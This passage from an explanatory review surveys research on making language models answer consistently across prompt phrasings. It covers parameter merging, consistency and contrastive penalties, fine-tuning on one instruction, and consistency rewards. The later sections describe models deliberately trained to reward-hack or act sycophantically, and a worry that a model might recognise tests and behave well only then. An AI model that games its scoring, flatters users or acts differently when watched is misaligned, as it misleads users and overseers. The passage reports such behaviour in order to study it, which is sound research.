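Merging nearly halved the variance between phrasings on individual questions in the two small models, where Sadrieh trained all the parameters. Accuracy fell on Llama 3.2-1B but not on Qwen3-0.6B, so only the Qwen result clearly counts as stabilising. The variance measure also leaves out questions that a model gets wrong under every phrasing, so a model can improve its score by failing a question every time instead of sometimes. Of six questions where ordinary training gave very unstable answers, the merged version answered four the same way under every phrasing,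 but one of those four answers was wrong.

Merging can also worsen results under the phrasing it overrides. The benefit of a training step under phrasing B is approximately what you get by multiplying each of B's values by the matching value in the step and adding the products. This gives 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = +0.1 for the ordinary average and 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.55 = −0.075 for the merged step. This may be why merging made answers to individual questions steadier but was not the best method for closing the overall gap between the best and worst phrasings.

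The 57 per cent figure also makes the conflict look greater than it is. If five phrasings each pushed every parameter up or down at random, at least two would disagree on 94 per cent of the parameters.

Merging lost its advantage in the two larger models. Sadrieh trained both with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters, and suggests that LoRA updates don't line up parameter by parameter. But neither of the two smaller models used LoRA, so we can't separate its effect from that of size.

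### Why the penalties failed to transfer

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, found that plain training on several phrasings mostly matched or beat both penalties. With every method, the gap between the best and worst phrasings remained at 40 to 57 per cent of performance. The gap shrank when models only had to rank a list of given answers, so some of it comes from the form of the answers.

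In the Llama models, the consistency loss produced the closest agreement between phrasings on new examples of the training tasks, but this advantage disappeared on new tasks. The loss also had little left to improve, because training on several phrasings without it had already reduced divergence to between a half and a fifth of its level after training on one phrasing.

The contrastive penalty separated questions far better than any other method at the last token of the correct answer, where it compared hidden states during training. This advantage almost disappeared at the last token of the question, where the model has to start answering. The comparison questions always had different answers, so the model could probably satisfy the penalty by representing the answer it had just read.

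Sadrieh therefore moved the penalty to the last token of the question in the two small models. The hidden states for different phrasings then grouped much more clearly by question, but accuracy fell by 0.4 and 4.4 points and the answers were no more consistent. Making the hidden states more similar was evidently not enough, although Liu and Chu had reduced sensitivity by making the hidden states of two prompts identical.

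Sadrieh and Štefánik also compared training with putting four worked examples in the prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama 3.2-1B averaged 0.05 with neither, 0.19 with the examples and 0.48 after training on a single phrasing. Qwen3-8B averaged 0.43 with neither, 0.66 with the examples and 0.67 with the best training method. With the worst phrasing, it scored 0.47 with the examples and about 0.48 after training on several phrasings. For the more capable model, the examples were nearly as effective as training, although they add to the cost of every request.

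### Training on a single instruction

Most companies that adapt a model to a task train it with one fixed instruction. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, tested whether this also makes the model steadier under other wordings. The models judged whether a passage answers a search query, and Choi measured how well they ranked passages under ten paraphrases that were not used in training. The table gives the standard deviation across paraphrases of a ranking score that runs from 0 to 1:

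| Model | Before training | After training with a short instruction | After training with a detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.091 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.019 |

Sensitivity fell by 54 to 71 per cent in the two smaller models. In the largest model, neither the short nor the detailed instruction changed sensitivity by a statistically significant amount, but their effects differed significantly from each other. A third instruction, also more detailed than the short one, gave nearly the same result as the detailed one. The three instructions differed in both length and explicitness, so it isn't clear which property mattered.

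A model can improve on average even if its standard deviation rises after training. With the detailed instruction, Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 0.710 to 0.729, and it improved under eight of the ten paraphrases, though not equally under each.

These results look much better than those of Sadrieh and Štefánik, probably because Choi trained and tested on the same task. On a second task, about product searches, the conclusion depended on the scoring method. Sensitivity appeared to rise after training when Qwen3-8B wrote its answers, but not when a program compared the probabilities of the two labels, even though over 99.8 per cent of the written answers were valid. The differences were at most half a percentage point.

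### Rewarding consistency directly

Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it can't detect that two acceptable-looking answers contradict each other. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should score groups of answers together. For related inputs x₁ and x₂ with outputs y₁ and y₂, a function φ is 0 if the answers fit together and −1 if they don't. Training then maximises

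ordinary objective + λ × average of φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)

where λ sets how much consistency counts. The relation doesn't have to be sameness. If a model learns that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan, it should also reject the claim that the Meiji era fell in the country's feudal period. Pres and colleagues argue that judging whether two answers fit together is often easier than writing the right one, so a language model could do much of the judging.

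Their paper is a proposal and reports no new experiments. Sadrieh and Štefánik's results count somewhat against it, because they tested two existing ways of optimising consistency, the consistency loss and contrastive alignment, and neither reliably beat plain training on several phrasings. But they tested only one version of each method, on small models, and the proposal also includes reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a score for its outputs.

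*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (November 2025) applied reinforcement learning to drift. It rewarded models for staying in their assigned persona and agreeing with their earlier lines. Training cut inconsistency by more than 55 per cent when models played a patient, a student and a chat partner. Perfect consistency would be unrealistic, though, as it would be for simulated survey respondents.

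Developers can also train a model on principles instead of putting them in its prompt. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's new constitution*, which it uses to train its general-access Claude models. The document mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, with firm rules for some high-stakes cases. A reason can apply to situations that a rule doesn't cover, and it can justify different answers in different situations. But the constitution describes intended behaviour, so it is not evidence of how consistent Claude's answers are.

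### The risk of entrenching mistakes

If a model already has a bad habit, training it to agree with itself may strengthen the habit. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this on 108 models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. They then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Two of these teach a model to respond to a prompt containing a misleading cue, such as a user's mistaken opinion, as it would without the cue. One matches the outputs and the other the hidden states:

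| Fault | Runs in which it became less common, all methods | Average change when matching outputs | Average change when matching hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | 63% | −48.5 points | −55.2 points |
| Emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after narrow training) | 72% | −17.5 points | −17.2 points |
| Reliance on misleading patterns in the data | 50% | −13.2 points | +9.5 points |
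| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 points | +18.8 points |

Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy increased because it is a stable habit, while reward hacking takes many forms and so breaks down more easily. The sycophantic models often gave sycophantic answers even without the cue, so training on those answers spread the sycophancy. Earlier work had found that the same two methods reduce sycophancy in models that behave well without the cue.

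Training models on their own answers, with no selection or comparison, also reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points, so consistency does not account for all of the improvement. This training left sycophancy nearly unchanged. Consistency training also made models comply more often with harmful requests in 489 of 494 runs, although the average compliance score rose only from 0.003 to 0.113.

The risk seems smaller for models that have already had assistant training. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in base Llama models but had almost no net effect on the instruction-tuned versions. Africa and Mani recommend removing stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training and testing for them again afterwards.

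Pres and colleagues accept that consistency alone isn't a safe target. A model that told every patient to see a doctor would never contradict itself, so they would combine the consistency score with a reward for helpful and specific answers. They also discuss the worry that strong pressure for consistency could give a model a stable picture of itself, which might help it recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. They reply that a model that can reliably describe its own behaviour should be easier to oversee, but this assumes the training makes its descriptions honest.

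Another objection is that a consistent model may stop responding to differences that matter. Pres and colleagues call this an open empirical question, but their framework lets developers specify when answers should change. For example, developers could train a medical chatbot to give the same advice when two messages describe the same headache in different words, but different advice when one of the messages adds a stiff neck.
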